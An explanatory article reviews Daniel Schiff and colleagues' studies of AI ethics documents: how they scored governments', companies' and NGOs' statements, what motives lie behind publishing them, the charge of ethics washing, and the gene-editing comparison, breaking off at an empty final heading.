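# Daniel Schiff and GRAIL's Research on AI Ethics Documents and the Gap Between Principles and Practice

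## What are AI ethics documents, and who compared them?

An AI ethics document is a statement that an organization publishes on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). These documents include codes of ethics, lists of principles, guidelines, frameworks, and national AI strategies with a section on ethics. Governments, companies and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) began to issue them in large numbers around 2016, and by 2019 more than 80 existed in English.

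Scholars soon started to collect and compare AI ethics documents, mostly to see which principles they had in common. Daniel Schiff, then a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), and three colleagues instead studied such documents to learn where governments, companies and NGOs disagree, which issues almost everyone overlooks, why organizations write these documents and whether the documents have any effect. With other co-authors, Schiff also studied why organizations that publish principles so often fail to act on them.

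### What the documents are

*What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) describes documents ranging from a one-page code of ethics to policy strategies of over a hundred pages. A company's one-page code can state a handful of principles, with perhaps a sentence explaining each, but has little room to name the staff who will apply them or settle what happens when two principles conflict. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2019, fills 294 pages, with long discussions of human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, transparency, accountability and the prevention of misuse. Most documents fall between these lengths. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 14 pages for companies, 39 for governments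 and 46 for NGOs.

AI ethics documents, whether short codes or long treatises, often give the official view of the organization that issued them, unlike scholarly articles, which give their authors' views. For that reason, Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, treat such documents as evidence of how powerful institutions view AI's effects and what they intend to do about them.

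Few of the documents are codes of ethics in the strict sense. The philosopher Michael Davis, on whose work the 2022 chapter relies, reserves that term for standards that guide the members of a particular organization or profession, as a medical association's code guides physicians. Such a code gives newcomers the rules, helps members settle disputes and lets outsiders know what to expect. Many AI ethics documents have no defined audience, and many call certain issues important without setting rules for them. Still, most set standards for developers and users that go beyond common morality, so they partly resemble professional codes.

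The team included a document if it was public, dated from January 2016 to July 2019, available in English or in a decent translation, and seriously concerned with both AI and ethics. They left out academic research, opinion articles, speeches, and most laws and industry standards. They also excluded documents on data or technology ethics in general, and documents on a single application such as self-driving cars. These rules make the collection coherent, but they exclude a company's work on algorithmic bias if it appears in a broad data policy or an internal manual, however seriously the company took the problem.

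### Why so many appeared from 2016

AI investment and research surged in the 2010s. Schiff and colleagues attribute this to computers becoming powerful enough to run deep neural networks and to the enormous quantities of data from online shopping, search and social media. Image recognition and language processing improved quickly. Large technology companies reorganized their businesses around AI, and forecasters put its economic impact in the trillions.

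Worries about AI grew along with the investment. Facial recognition made widespread surveillance practical. Algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or a job could reproduce society's biases with little public scrutiny. Economists again debated whether automation destroys more jobs than it creates. One response was to publish statements of ethics. Companies and universities also created courses on AI ethics, some firms set up governance boards, governments convened task forces, and new organizations such as AI Now formed to work on the subject.

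The first documents encouraged the publication of others. Governments cited NGOs' principles, and several, including India and Mexico, pointed to other countries' strategies when they introduced their own. It is harder to tell from this research how much came before 2016, because the team's search began that year, which Schiff and colleagues call the starting point for most documents of this type.

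### The search for consensus

In their 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues catalog twelve earlier studies by other scholars, ten of which analyzed a set of documents. Nearly all of them reduced the contents to a short list of principles, usually five to ten, and most concluded that a global consensus was forming.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena conducted the largest of these surveys, published in 2019. They coded 84 documents and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. The documents gave much less attention to sustainability and solidarity. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted the contents of 36 prominent sets of principles into eight themes. Privacy, fairness and transparency appear again, along with accountability, safety, human control over the technology,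 responsible conduct by professionals, and the advancement of human values.

Of those who compared AI ethics documents, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls condensed the principles the most. They extracted 47 principles from six high-profile documents and argued that all 47 fit under five headings. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how an AI system works and hold someone accountable for it.

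Three teams with different samples and methods arrived at similar lists, which is decent evidence that the documents overlap on paper but weaker evidence that they agree. Jessica Morley and colleagues called the consensus "fragile", and an example from the 2021 article shows why. Schiff and colleagues point out that one document may use "justice" to mean the courts and criminal law, while another uses it to mean fairness and equality. If a survey puts both under one heading, the documents can appear to agree when they only share a word.

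### What Schiff and colleagues wanted to add

The 2021 article's case for studying differences starts with the fact that two organizations can endorse the same principle and still behave differently. Two organizations that both list privacy may interpret it differently or rank it differently against their other aims. They may also disagree about who is responsible for protecting it and whether a government regulator should oversee them. A table that records only whether privacy appears doesn't show these differences.

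If most organizations neglect an issue, a search for what their documents have in common will miss it too, because there is little text to find. Schiff and colleagues worried that such neglected topics might never reach policymakers' agendas.

Earlier surveys of AI ethics documents had typically marked each of a few broad topics as present or absent. Schiff and colleagues used 25 ethics topics, distinguished a passing mention from a substantive discussion, and compared the results for governments, companies and NGOs. The longer list let them treat bias and inequality as separate topics. Each can cause the other, but the documents often discussed them separately. Keeping them apart distinguishes a company that writes at length about biased algorithms but never mentions inequality from one that covers both.

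Earlier researchers had already noticed gaps and differences in AI ethics documents. Thilo Hagendorff, who read 21 guidelines, complained that they neglect existential threats and the erosion of social cohesion. Angela Daly and colleagues noted that AI's energy use and hidden human labor were missing. Yi Zeng and colleagues found that companies stressed collaboration more than security and privacy, and Martin Gibert and colleagues observed that governments and companies assigned responsibility for solutions to different parties. These were mostly side observations in studies of 7 to 27 documents. Schiff and colleagues went further by making difference their main subject, with a much larger sample and many more government documents than was usual.

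### The publications in order

Four people compared the documents. Three were at Georgia Tech: Schiff, who studied public policy; Justin Biddle, a philosopher of science and technology; and Jason Borenstein, who directed the university's graduate programs in research ethics. The fourth, Kelly Laas, was a librarian at the Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech) who specialized in codes of ethics. The four began reading documents together in August 2018. In July 2019 they started formal coding, which meant reading each document against a fixed list of questions and recording the answers as scores.

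Their first publication came in February 2020 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It covers 88 documents. The coding was still under way, so the paper contains no scores for ethics topics and no measured comparison of the sectors. Those findings are in the 2021 article. The AIES paper is an early discussion of who writes the documents, why, and with what possible effects. Schiff and colleagues propose six types of motive and suggest which features might make a document more likely to succeed, but they don't test either idea.

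Public bodies had produced 50 of the 88 documents, companies 20 and NGOs 18. The companies were mostly large multinationals such as Microsoft, Google, IBM, Baidu and Tencent, and the governments were mostly those of rich countries, plus a few big emerging economies. Schiff and colleagues feared that this mix of authors would tilt the discussion toward the concerns of wealthy service economies, such as finance and healthcare, and away from agriculture or basic infrastructure. The Indian and Mexican strategies both warn that automation could take work from their citizens and return it to richer countries. The Mexican strategy itself had foreign authors, the British Embassy in Mexico and the firm Oxford Insights, who wrote it with a group called C Minds.

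Some of this imbalance may exist because the team read only documents available in English. In the 2022 chapter, Schiff and colleagues concede that they may have missed some documents but maintain that low-income countries are still underrepresented. That seems likely, though a collection in one language cannot establish how large the imbalance is.

The second publication is the 2021 article in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, which appeared after the coding was complete. From 224 candidates, the team kept 112 documents from 25 countries: 54 from the public sector, 26 from companies and 32 from NGOs. The article covered the same period as the AIES paper, but the number of NGO documents had grown from 18 to 32. Much of this growth probably came from early 2020, when the team checked its collection against the 84 documents in Jobin's survey and a list by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.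 The article contains the project's best-known finding, a comparison of the three sectors. Companies covered fewer topics, discussed law less and consulted fewer people than the other two groups. The team also released its scores in *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, under the names of Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues.

The authors could describe their dataset as among the largest at the time, but others have since passed it. The *Worldwide AI Ethics* database holds 200 policies and guidelines, and version 2.0 of a similar collection holds 436 documents, according to Télécom Paris' *mapaie datasheet*.

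The third publication is the 2022 chapter in a Springer volume on codes of ethics. It uses the same 112 documents and reports no new scores. Schiff and colleagues review the earlier surveys, arrange the six motives more clearly, and look for lessons in the editing of human embryos. Scientists, governments and companies had issued a similar wave of ethics statements about that technology, and a fairly clear norm emerged.

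In a separate line of work, Schiff wrote two more papers with different co-authors, Bogdana Rakova, Ayesh, Fanti and Lennon. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) and *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI* (2021) cover what happens after an organization has published its principles, when its engineers still have to build something. Schiff and the co-authors offer five explanations for the gap between principles and practice, and propose narrowing it with impact assessment, a repeated check of a system's effects on people.

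### Schiff, GRAIL and AGORA

Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2012 Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, followed by a master's degree in social policy, four years at an education nonprofit in Philadelphia and a doctorate from Georgia Tech in 2022. Schiff next moved to Purdue University in Indiana, and spent part of 2022 and 2023 on leave as head of responsible AI at the bank JP Morgan Chase. Schiff also served as secretary of the group behind IEEE 7010, a 2020 recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Purdue's *Faculty promotions and tenure approved by trustees* (2026) gives Schiff's present rank as associate professor of political science, effective August 17, 2026.

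Schiff and the political scientist Kaylyn Jackson Schiff founded the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) at Purdue in 2022 and direct it together. According to Purdue University's *GRAIL researchers explore social, political implications of AI as legislation expands*, the lab has brought together more than 40 faculty, students and affiliates from six universities. The 2020 and 2021 papers on the document collection came out before the lab existed, and all three publications from the project list Georgia Tech and Illinois Tech as the authors' institutions. People often associate the studies with GRAIL because Schiff now works there.

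At GRAIL, Schiff has moved from collecting ethics statements to collecting mainly laws and policies. He does this through AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the lab builds with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The archive opened in 2024, and CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* reports that it holds more than 1,000 laws, regulations and standards. That total is not directly comparable with the earlier 112, because an AGORA document can be a single AI-related portion of a longer text, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* explains.

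## How do documents from governments, companies and NGOs differ?

Schiff and colleagues found that company documents covered a narrower range of topics than those of governments and NGOs, and that each sector had its own priorities. Governments wrote about jobs and economic growth, companies about problems that engineers can try to fix, and NGOs about a wider mix that included holding governments and companies to account. Differences in document length probably explain some of the gap in range between companies and the other two sectors.

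### How the team scored the documents

The team found candidate documents through web searches, citations, news and existing lists, including one by the Future of Life Institute. Two people independently judged whether each document was about both AI and ethics. The team accepted that a document was about AI if its writers considered it to be, which avoided an argument over definitions. When an organization had issued several versions, the team kept only the latest one before the July 2019 cutoff.

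The team then assigned each document to one of the three sectors. They counted all universities, including state universities, as NGOs because their documents resembled NGO documents in goals and process. They assigned documents with several authors to the sector of the first author listed. These choices are debatable, but the main results barely changed when the team moved a few organizations to other sectors.

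The 25 topics came out of the documents themselves. The four researchers read a few, drafted a list, all scored the same two documents, compared their answers and revised the list, then did the same with two more. The final list runs from familiar topics such as privacy and transparency to workforce diversity, cultural sensitivity and people's emotional relationships with robots. Each topic received one of three scores:

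- 0 if the document did not mention it.
- 1 ("minor") if the document mentioned it in passing or left it undeveloped.
- 2 ("substantive") if it had its own section or principle, or if the discussion covered at least two of the following: what the topic means, why it matters and what to do about it.

The threshold for "substantive" depended on the document's length. In a one-page code, a single sentence could receive a 2 if it clearly expressed one of the topics.

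Two other scales described how an organization wrote its document and how the document addressed the law. On participation, a document scored 1 (closed) if a single organization or a small committee wrote it, 2 (semi-open) if several organizations or a moderate number of people did, and 3 (participatory) if it had many contributors, often through workshops or a public comment period. On engagement with law, a document scored 0 if it didn't mention regulation or merely called it important, 1 if it named a relevant law, even in passing, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, and 2 if it discussed how a particular law applies to AI ethics.

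Schiff scored all 112 documents, and the other three researchers took turns as the second scorer. The pairs spent more than 40 hours reconciling their answers and took the hard cases to the whole team. They tried to avoid inferring much beyond what a document said. If a document warned that AI may harm some groups more than others, they counted it as discussing inequality, but they counted it as discussing vulnerable populations only if it named a specific group.

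Schiff read every document, which kept the standard consistent, but any quirk in his reading would affect the entire dataset. The article's main text gives no figure for how often the two scorers agreed before discussing their scores, so readers can't judge how much the scores depend on interpretation. The team also merged, renamed and removed several topics after scoring had begun.

### How breadth and depth work

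Breadth is the number of topics a document mentions, and depth is its average score across all 25 topics, with 2 points for a substantive topic and 1 for a minor one. The two are closely linked because each topic mentioned raises both. Suppose a company's document has 7 substantive topics and 5 minor ones. Its breadth is 12, and its depth is (7 × 2 + 5 × 1)/25 = 0.76. If a government's document has 10 substantive topics and 6 minor ones, its breadth is 16, and its depth is (10 × 2 + 6 × 1)/25 = 1.04.

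The company and government documents cover the topics they discuss in almost equal depth, with average scores of 19/12 = 1.58 and 26/16 = 1.63. The company's overall depth score is much lower because 13 of its 25 topics score zero, compared with 9 for the government. A document can therefore score low on depth without treating any of the topics it discusses superficially.

### What the scores showed

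The averages that Schiff and colleagues report look much like the invented ones:

| | Governments | Companies | NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 26 | 32 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 14 | 46 |
| Breadth (0 to 25) | 16.6 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1.02 |
| Semi-open or participatory | about three-quarters | about one-quarter | similar to governments |
| Discuss how a particular law applies | more than half | about one in five | about one in three |

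Company documents fall about one standard deviation below the overall average on both breadth and depth. The difference is larger on participation than on law. About half of the government documents reached the highest participation score, while roughly three-quarters of the company documents were closed. Several companies used these documents to call for diverse public participation in AI, but often didn't follow that advice in their own drafting.

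The sectors agreed on which topics matter most. The five with the highest average scores were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. That closely matches the earlier surveys, even though those used shorter lists of principles.

Priorities diverged below these five. Governments gave much more attention to unemployment and economic growth than NGOs did, and companies gave them even less than NGOs. NGOs scored higher than companies on accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability, and higher than governments on bias, manipulation, cultural sensitivity and AI's effects on how people treat one another. Companies seldom had the highest score on any topic, so their priorities show mainly in their own rankings, where social responsibility, trust, bias, transparency, consent and manipulation placed relatively high.

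Schiff and colleagues note that AI developers can claim to address several of the companies' favored topics with better engineering. A firm can test a lending algorithm for bias and adjust it without asking whether it should automate loans. The team drew these contrasts from average scores and rankings. With only 26 company documents, small differences on a single topic don't mean much.

Government documents mentioned about one more topic on average than NGO documents, although Schiff and colleagues wrote in an April 2021 summary that NGOs have "the most ethical breadth overall". The article supports a narrower claim, that NGOs raised some topics the other sectors tended to skip.

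### What almost everyone left out

Six topics received the least attention: cultural sensitivity, psychological impacts, misinformation, effects on human relationships, human-robot relationships, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) together with existential threats. AGI means AI that could match people across a wide range of intellectual work, and an existential threat could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

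The documents that did discuss AGI and existential threats mostly dismissed them as uncertain or unrealistic and argued against prioritizing them now. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2016 White House report and a 2018 Austrian one as examples. They don't take a side, but they warn that these dismissals could seriously concern people who work on keeping advanced AI safe and aligned with human values.

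The social topics may have received less attention because they are subtler than privacy or transparency. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that organizations thought about ethics in terms of duties and consequences, which gives less weight to relationships and character. Human–robot relationships scored low partly because the team excluded documents that were mainly about robots.

These findings cover documents from before mid-2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The low ranking of misinformation in particular may not hold for documents written since text and image generators came into wide use.

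### Why the sectors might differ

Schiff and colleagues explain the differences using "ethical frames", meaning an organization's basic assumptions about what counts as an ethical problem and who should solve it. They borrow the idea from Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark, who had looked for assumptions that AI ethics documents share. Schiff and colleagues ask how assumptions vary by sector.

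One possible explanation is that organizations see themselves as responsible for different things. Governments look after the national economy, companies look after their customers and shareholders, and NGOs act as watchdogs. Some companies mention unemployment but consider it the government's responsibility. Schiff and colleagues question this division because, if companies are responsible only for building better products, nobody may examine their business practices. They suggest that companies could do more to prevent job losses themselves, with incentives from governments.

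Organizations may also disagree about who should decide. Greene and colleagues had argued that AI ethics documents treat ethics as a matter for experts, with the public as a group to educate and survey. Schiff and colleagues found this more true of companies than of governments and NGOs, which mostly involved a wider group. A wider group may raise more issues, but it may also have little influence, and an organization can hold workshops mainly to make its decisions look legitimate.

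The remaining explanation concerns values. Companies ranked social responsibility and trust high but covered fewer topics and engaged less with law, so Schiff and colleagues suspect that company statements partly substitute for real concern. The researchers are nearly as critical of governments, which stressed growth and jobs without a matching increase in attention to inequality or human rights. Governments were usually more open than companies about their economic aims. Many wanted AI to strengthen their country against its rivals, and some treated ethics as an obstacle to innovation. When they discussed workers who might lose their jobs, they often accepted the losses as a necessary result of progress and proposed retraining, giving less attention to larger changes to the social safety net.

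Schiff reached a similar conclusion about schools in *Education for AI, not AI for Education* (2022), a separate study of 24 national AI strategies. The strategies treated education mainly as a way to train AI experts and prepare workers, and they contained little about the use of AI in teaching or the ethical problems it raises.

All three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true. The scores can't distinguish between them, because a company that thinks unemployment is someone else's responsibility and one that doesn't care about it would both score 0.

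### How well the differences hold up

The gap in depth is the weakest result. In a footnote, Schiff and colleagues report that when they left out topics a document did not cover, all three sectors averaged between about 1.5 and 1.63. Dividing the published averages gives roughly 1.54 for governments, 1.58 for companies and 1.65 for NGOs. So companies do not appear to treat their chosen topics more superficially than governments do, at least on this scale. Their depth score is lower mostly because they cover fewer topics.

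The scale can't show that the sectors are equally thorough, either. Because what counts as "substantive" depends on a document's length, one clear sentence in a short company code can get the same score of 2 as a whole chapter in a government document. This rule makes the scores fairer to short documents but leaves out much of what people usually mean by depth.

Length is a more serious problem for breadth, which is not adjusted for it. A 46-page report has many more chances to mention a topic than a 14-page one, and even a passing mention counts. Per page, companies covered about twice as many topics as governments. That comparison favors companies, because a long document eventually runs out of new topics to add from a list of only 25, but it shows why length matters. The regressions behind the sector comparison each included only one factor, so they did not adjust for length.

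Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that length could account for some of their findings, but argue that how an organization chooses to present its priorities is itself meaningful. This is reasonable, since Microsoft or Google could easily write 40 pages. But a short code for customers and a national strategy serve different purposes, so a difference between them might reflect the type of document more than its writers' concerns. Comparing documents of similar type and length would help, and other researchers could do this because Schiff and colleagues have made the dataset available to anyone with a free IEEE account.

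Length may also affect the participation scores. The team relied on the information in each document about how it was created and did not ask the organizations for further details. A two-page code has little room to describe workshops, so some companies may have consulted more widely than their scores suggest. The team concedes this, but argues that it matters whether organizations choose to mention participation at all.

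Governments make law, and many of their documents were meant to prepare for future regulation. Companies had more reason to write about complying with existing rules and reassuring customers. Schiff and colleagues accept that engagement with law is an imperfect sign of how seriously an organization takes ethics. A company could have excellent internal reviews and training and still score 0 on this measure. The researchers had wanted better signs, such as plans for monitoring, but these were too rare or too vague to score reliably.

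Documents with closed drafting processes covered fewer topics, but this is only a correlation. Many of them came from companies, which also wrote shorter documents for different readers. Comparing open and closed documents within the same sector would help isolate the effect of participation, but only about six or seven company documents were semi-open or participatory, too few to support a firm conclusion. Schiff and colleagues suggest that participation does shape priorities, though they also describe the correlations as inconclusive.

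The effect of the English-language rule is harder to assess. It would distort the comparison of sectors only if the missing documents differed by sector, which they might. A multinational company usually publishes in English, while a smaller country's ministry or a local NGO may not, so the collection could overrepresent governments and NGOs with an international audience.

I trust the findings that companies published narrower documents and that governments put more weight on the economy. The evidence that companies think less carefully about ethics is much weaker.

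### What later studies add

The closest comparison is *Worldwide AI Ethics*, which Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and ten co-authors published in 2023. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages and sorted their contents into 17 groups of principles. They also included documents on robotics, data science and software, which Schiff's team had mostly left out. Although the review is newer, nearly two-thirds of its documents date from 2017 to 2019, so it covers largely the same period with a broader selection of documents.

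The study by Corrêa and colleagues supports the consensus on transparency, fairness, privacy and reliability, but also shows some differences between sectors. The most common principle was transparency in government documents (89.5%), reliability in company documents (87.5%) and fairness in NGO documents (88.2%). These results fit the earlier findings reasonably well, especially companies' emphasis on reliability, an engineering problem. But a sector's most common principle doesn't show how much the other sectors neglected it. Corrêa and colleagues also did not compare the breadth of documents across sectors, so the main finding of the 2021 study still lacks a direct replication.

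In their collection, only 18.7% of the government documents proposed legally binding rules. Governments may discuss law more than companies do, but most of those in the collection still preferred voluntary guidance.

Corrêa and colleagues found little in the documents about labor rights, sustainability or truthfulness. Only 1.5% of the documents focused mainly on long-term problems such as superintelligent AI, but another 52% combined short-term and long-term concerns. This combined group includes documents about job losses and the environment, so we can't tell how many discussed existential threats.

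More recent studies are narrower. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 documents from international bodies. It hand-codes six of them, including the OECD's AI recommendation and the EU AI Act, and finds 75 concepts, only 18 of which appear in all six. Documents from one broad sector can therefore differ a good deal, and an average for "governments" hides those differences.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI's public communication used terms such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" over time. OpenAI mostly discussed safety and risk, and did not adopt the ethical vocabulary of academics and advocates. This suggests that at least one leading company still frames the subject differently from NGOs, though one company may not represent the whole sector. *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry* (2025) covers many more organizations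 and deals directly with generative AI, but it compares fourteen industries with each other rather than comparing companies with governments and NGOs.

The largest of the newer projects, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, the archive of laws and policies that GRAIL helps to build. A language model scored the documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 types of risk. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. A one-sentence principle that earned full marks from Schiff's team would not meet that standard. AGORA consists mostly of US government documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate documents' coverage.

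## Why do organizations publish these documents, and do they have any effect?

Organizations publish AI ethics documents for mixed reasons, from real concern about harm to a wish for good publicity, and outsiders can rarely tell which dominates. The documents have clearly influenced one another, but there is much less evidence that they change how anyone builds or uses AI.

### Who writes them

Most of the governments and companies whose documents the 2020 AIES paper collected were rich governments and large companies, and Schiff and colleagues worried that this could hurt poorer countries. Rich countries already recruit skilled AI researchers from poorer ones. If they also export tutoring software and telehealth, governments in poorer countries may invest less in their own schools and clinics.

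Large technology companies have a similar advantage over small firms, consumers and even some governments. By recommending self-regulation, they may keep other options, such as stronger antitrust enforcement, out of the discussion. The 2022 chapter repeats a related complaint from Daniel Greene and colleagues that company documents draw scrutiny away from executives by assigning ethical responsibility to the designers of AI systems.

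NGO documents had the most varied authors, and some involved hundreds of participants and dozens of events. But NGOs usually have to persuade governments or companies to act, and some NGOs wrote in abstract terms for no clear audience.

These are reasonable worries, but the AIES paper gives no case in which an ethics document caused such harm. Countries would compete for researchers and markets even without these documents. The stronger concern is that governments read one another's strategies and may copy the priorities of whoever wrote first.

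### Six motives in three pairs

Schiff and colleagues proposed six motives for publishing an AI ethics document and grouped them in pairs: goals, strategies and signals.

The two goals are social responsibility, meaning a wish to benefit society and reduce harm, and competitive advantage, which can be economic or political. The team's main example of social responsibility is *Ethically Aligned Design*, the long IEEE treatise on human rights and well-being. For competitive advantage, they cite China's 2017 AI plan, which describes AI as a new focus of international competition, and Malta's strategy, whose stated aim is an advantage in the global economy.

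Organizations can use the strategies to reach either goal. An organization may write a document to plan its own work, as Qatar did with a blueprint for its national research system. It may also write one to influence the world outside, including the law. Microsoft argued in *The Future Computed* (2018) that AI needed to mature before governments wrote rules for it. A company can also use voluntary principles to persuade legislators that they don't need to act yet.

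The signals concern reputation. A government may want others to see it as a leader in AI, especially if they don't already see it that way. India's strategy lists the countries that had already published strategies and concludes that India must "take the plunge" to establish a leading role. An organization may also want to look socially responsible, whether or not it is. This is the only motive for which the AIES paper declines to name an example.

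An organization can have several of these motives at once. A company might lobby against a law to protect its profits or because it thinks the law would do harm, and it might advertise its good conduct partly to encourage competitors to behave better. The paper lists Mexico's strategy under three headings. Its authors hoped for an early mover's advantage, offered the document as a starting point for further planning, and were proud that Mexico was the first Latin American country to join what they called an "elite club".

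The typology is more useful than sorting documents into sincere and insincere ones, but it is hard to test. Nearly any document fits at least one of the six motives, and Schiff and colleagues admit that they had no systematic method for inferring which ones were at work. Their evidence is mostly what organizations wrote about themselves. That works fairly well for identifying leadership as a motive, since governments openly claim it, but a company that only wants to look ethical won't say so. In the 2022 chapter, the team recommends adding interviews and observation to the reading of documents.

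### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means trying to appear ethical without acting accordingly. Thilo Hagendorff went further than most critics and wrote that in AI, ethical considerations are "mainly used for public relations purposes". He cited the philosopher Paula Boddington in support, but as Schiff and colleagues point out, Boddington had only warned that codes might serve this purpose.

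They reply that some documents are hard to explain without assuming at least some concern for society. Their examples are *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the principles of the software company SAP. This is a fair answer to the claim that all AI ethics is public relations, but a weak defense of companies. Only one of the four comes from a company, and the evidence for SAP's sincerity is its own statement that it wants to improve people's lives.

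By contrast, the chapter also mentions that critics accused Google of ethics washing in 2019, partly because its AI ethics board allegedly had no real power to veto projects. Google abandoned the board soon after people objected to its membership. The episode is consistent with either ethics washing or a sincere plan that Google carried out badly. Neither Hagendorff nor Schiff's team has the evidence to say how common each motive is.

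### What effects the documents can have

A document can succeed at one aim and fail at another. A company's principles may improve its reputation but change nothing in its laboratories, and an NGO's declaration may shift public debate without leading to a law. Schiff and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of effect.

The best-documented effect of these documents is on other documents. The European Commission, Australia and the United Kingdom all acknowledged earlier work by NGOs, such as *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Asilomar AI Principles, a short list from a 2017 conference. Malta's government said the Asilomar principles would guide its strategy. Governments also used other countries' strategies to decide how to stand out. Denmark's government wrote that Europe should not copy the United States or China, which in its view invested heavily with little regard for ethics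 and privacy.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), an early response to the AIES paper, welcomed the large number of documents as a "healthy ecosystem" of viewpoints. The institute had contributed to the Montréal Declaration, so it was not a neutral observer. It also noted that organizations pick pieces from many documents, which makes it hard to attribute effects to any one of them.

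A document can lead an organization to create new review procedures, tools or jobs. SAP proposed a steering committee and an advisory board for AI ethics. Microsoft proposed "Responsible AI Champions" among its staff, and the US Defense Department's AI center later copied the idea. These are real organizational changes, but they don't prove that any product turned out differently.

Outside the organization, documents may affect other companies' practices, public debate, education and law. Some of this influence comes from what the documents leave out. A Finnish working group on AI and employment wrote that protecting the most vulnerable people was increasingly a task for social policy, but that its mandate did not include social policy proposals. Most documents in the collection mentioned inequality, but very few discussed welfare policies that might reduce it. Officials who rely on such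 documents may not consider those policies.

Many authors want most to influence law, and effects on law are the hardest to trace. The US government's 2016 research plan quoted the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the Asilomar principles. The quotation shows that officials had read the institute's work, but not that they would have chosen different policies without it.

### What might make a document succeed

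The AIES paper suggests five features that might predict success:

- **Engagement with law.** Authors who discuss particular laws and policies may find it easier to influence them than authors who only endorse broad principles.
- **Specificity.** A House of Lords committee recommended that a named UK body study the Open Banking model as a way to share personal data securely. Intel recommended that privacy rules should also apply to AI, which gives nobody in particular a task.
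- **Reach.** A document that many people read, cite or sign may have more influence. Publishing early may help.
- **Enforcement and monitoring.** An organization that accepts costly scrutiny, especially from independent outsiders, is less likely to be interested only in its image.
- **Follow-up.** Plans to revise a document, run pilot projects or keep consulting people suggest that the authors intend to continue the work.

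In the 2022 chapter, the team removed reach from the list and added public participation in the drafting. They didn't explain the removal, but reach is arguably as much a result of success as a cause, since people cite documents they already find useful.

Each of these features is a hypothesis about what makes a document effective. To test them, someone would have to record what happened after each document appeared and compare, say, specific documents with vague ones. The 2021 dataset includes scores for participation and law but no measure of results. The features would also work in different ways. Outside audits could directly change what a company does, while a discussion of law may only indicate that the authors were already serious about ethics.

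### Does reading a code change decisions?

In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested the simplest way a code of ethics could work, which is by changing the decisions of people who are given it. They presented 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with 11 scenarios from software work, each involving an ethical decision. Some participants received the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and a control group did not. The two groups' decisions did not differ significantly.

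Hagendorff cited this as evidence that ethics codes have almost no effect on practice. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that giving people a code just before they answer questions does little to change their answers. Participants faced no supervisor, audit or penalty, and nobody trained them to apply the code. With 168 people, the study could also have missed a small effect. It measured answers to hypothetical cases, so it doesn't show how developers behave under deadlines at work.

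Schiff and colleagues likewise conclude that the result doesn't prove codes are worthless. It is still bad news for organizations that publish principles and expect employees to absorb them. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues thought that principles alone are only "gently persuasive" and need a wider system of governance around them. The experiment is consistent with that view, though it didn't test whether principles work better within such a system.

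### The comparison with gene editing

The 2022 chapter presents human germline editing as a more hopeful precedent. Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a tool that made gene editing much easier, prompted many organizations to publish ethics statements in the 2010s. Carolyn Brokowski examined 61 of them from 2015 to 2018. In 65%, the authors opposed clinical use of germline editing for the time being. In 30% they took no clear position, and in 5% they were open to exploring it.

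Schiff and colleagues connect this agreement to national laws. They cite a survey of 39 countries by Motoko Araki and Tetsuya Ishii, which found that 29 banned the practice, nine had ambiguous rules and one, the United States, severely restricted it. They attribute the clear norm largely to a participatory process, and point to a 2018 international summit whose 500 participants included ethicists and patient representatives. For AI, they advise involving more people in writing the documents.

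The dates undermine the argument about law. Araki and Ishii published their survey in 2014, before any of the statements in Brokowski's sample, so those statements can't have caused the bans in the survey. The bans may instead have influenced the organizations, which endorsed a prohibition that many countries already had. An older document, such as the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, could have contributed to the bans. But that convention is a treaty, binding on the countries that ratify it, so it is better evidence that law has an effect than that voluntary statements do.

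The case for participation is not much stronger. The chapter describes the summits as gatherings of experts, and it doesn't compare them with a similar process that failed for another technology. The 2018 summit opened days after the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited viable human embryos. The existing norm hadn't stopped him, although scientists around the world condemned what he did.

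AI is also a harder subject for this kind of norm. Germline editing is one recognizable medical procedure, and a country can ban it without giving up much else. "AI" covers thousands of products, many already in daily use, and few people want to ban them all. A closer parallel to germline editing might be a narrow AI application that most governments already dislike.

### Have companies kept their promises?

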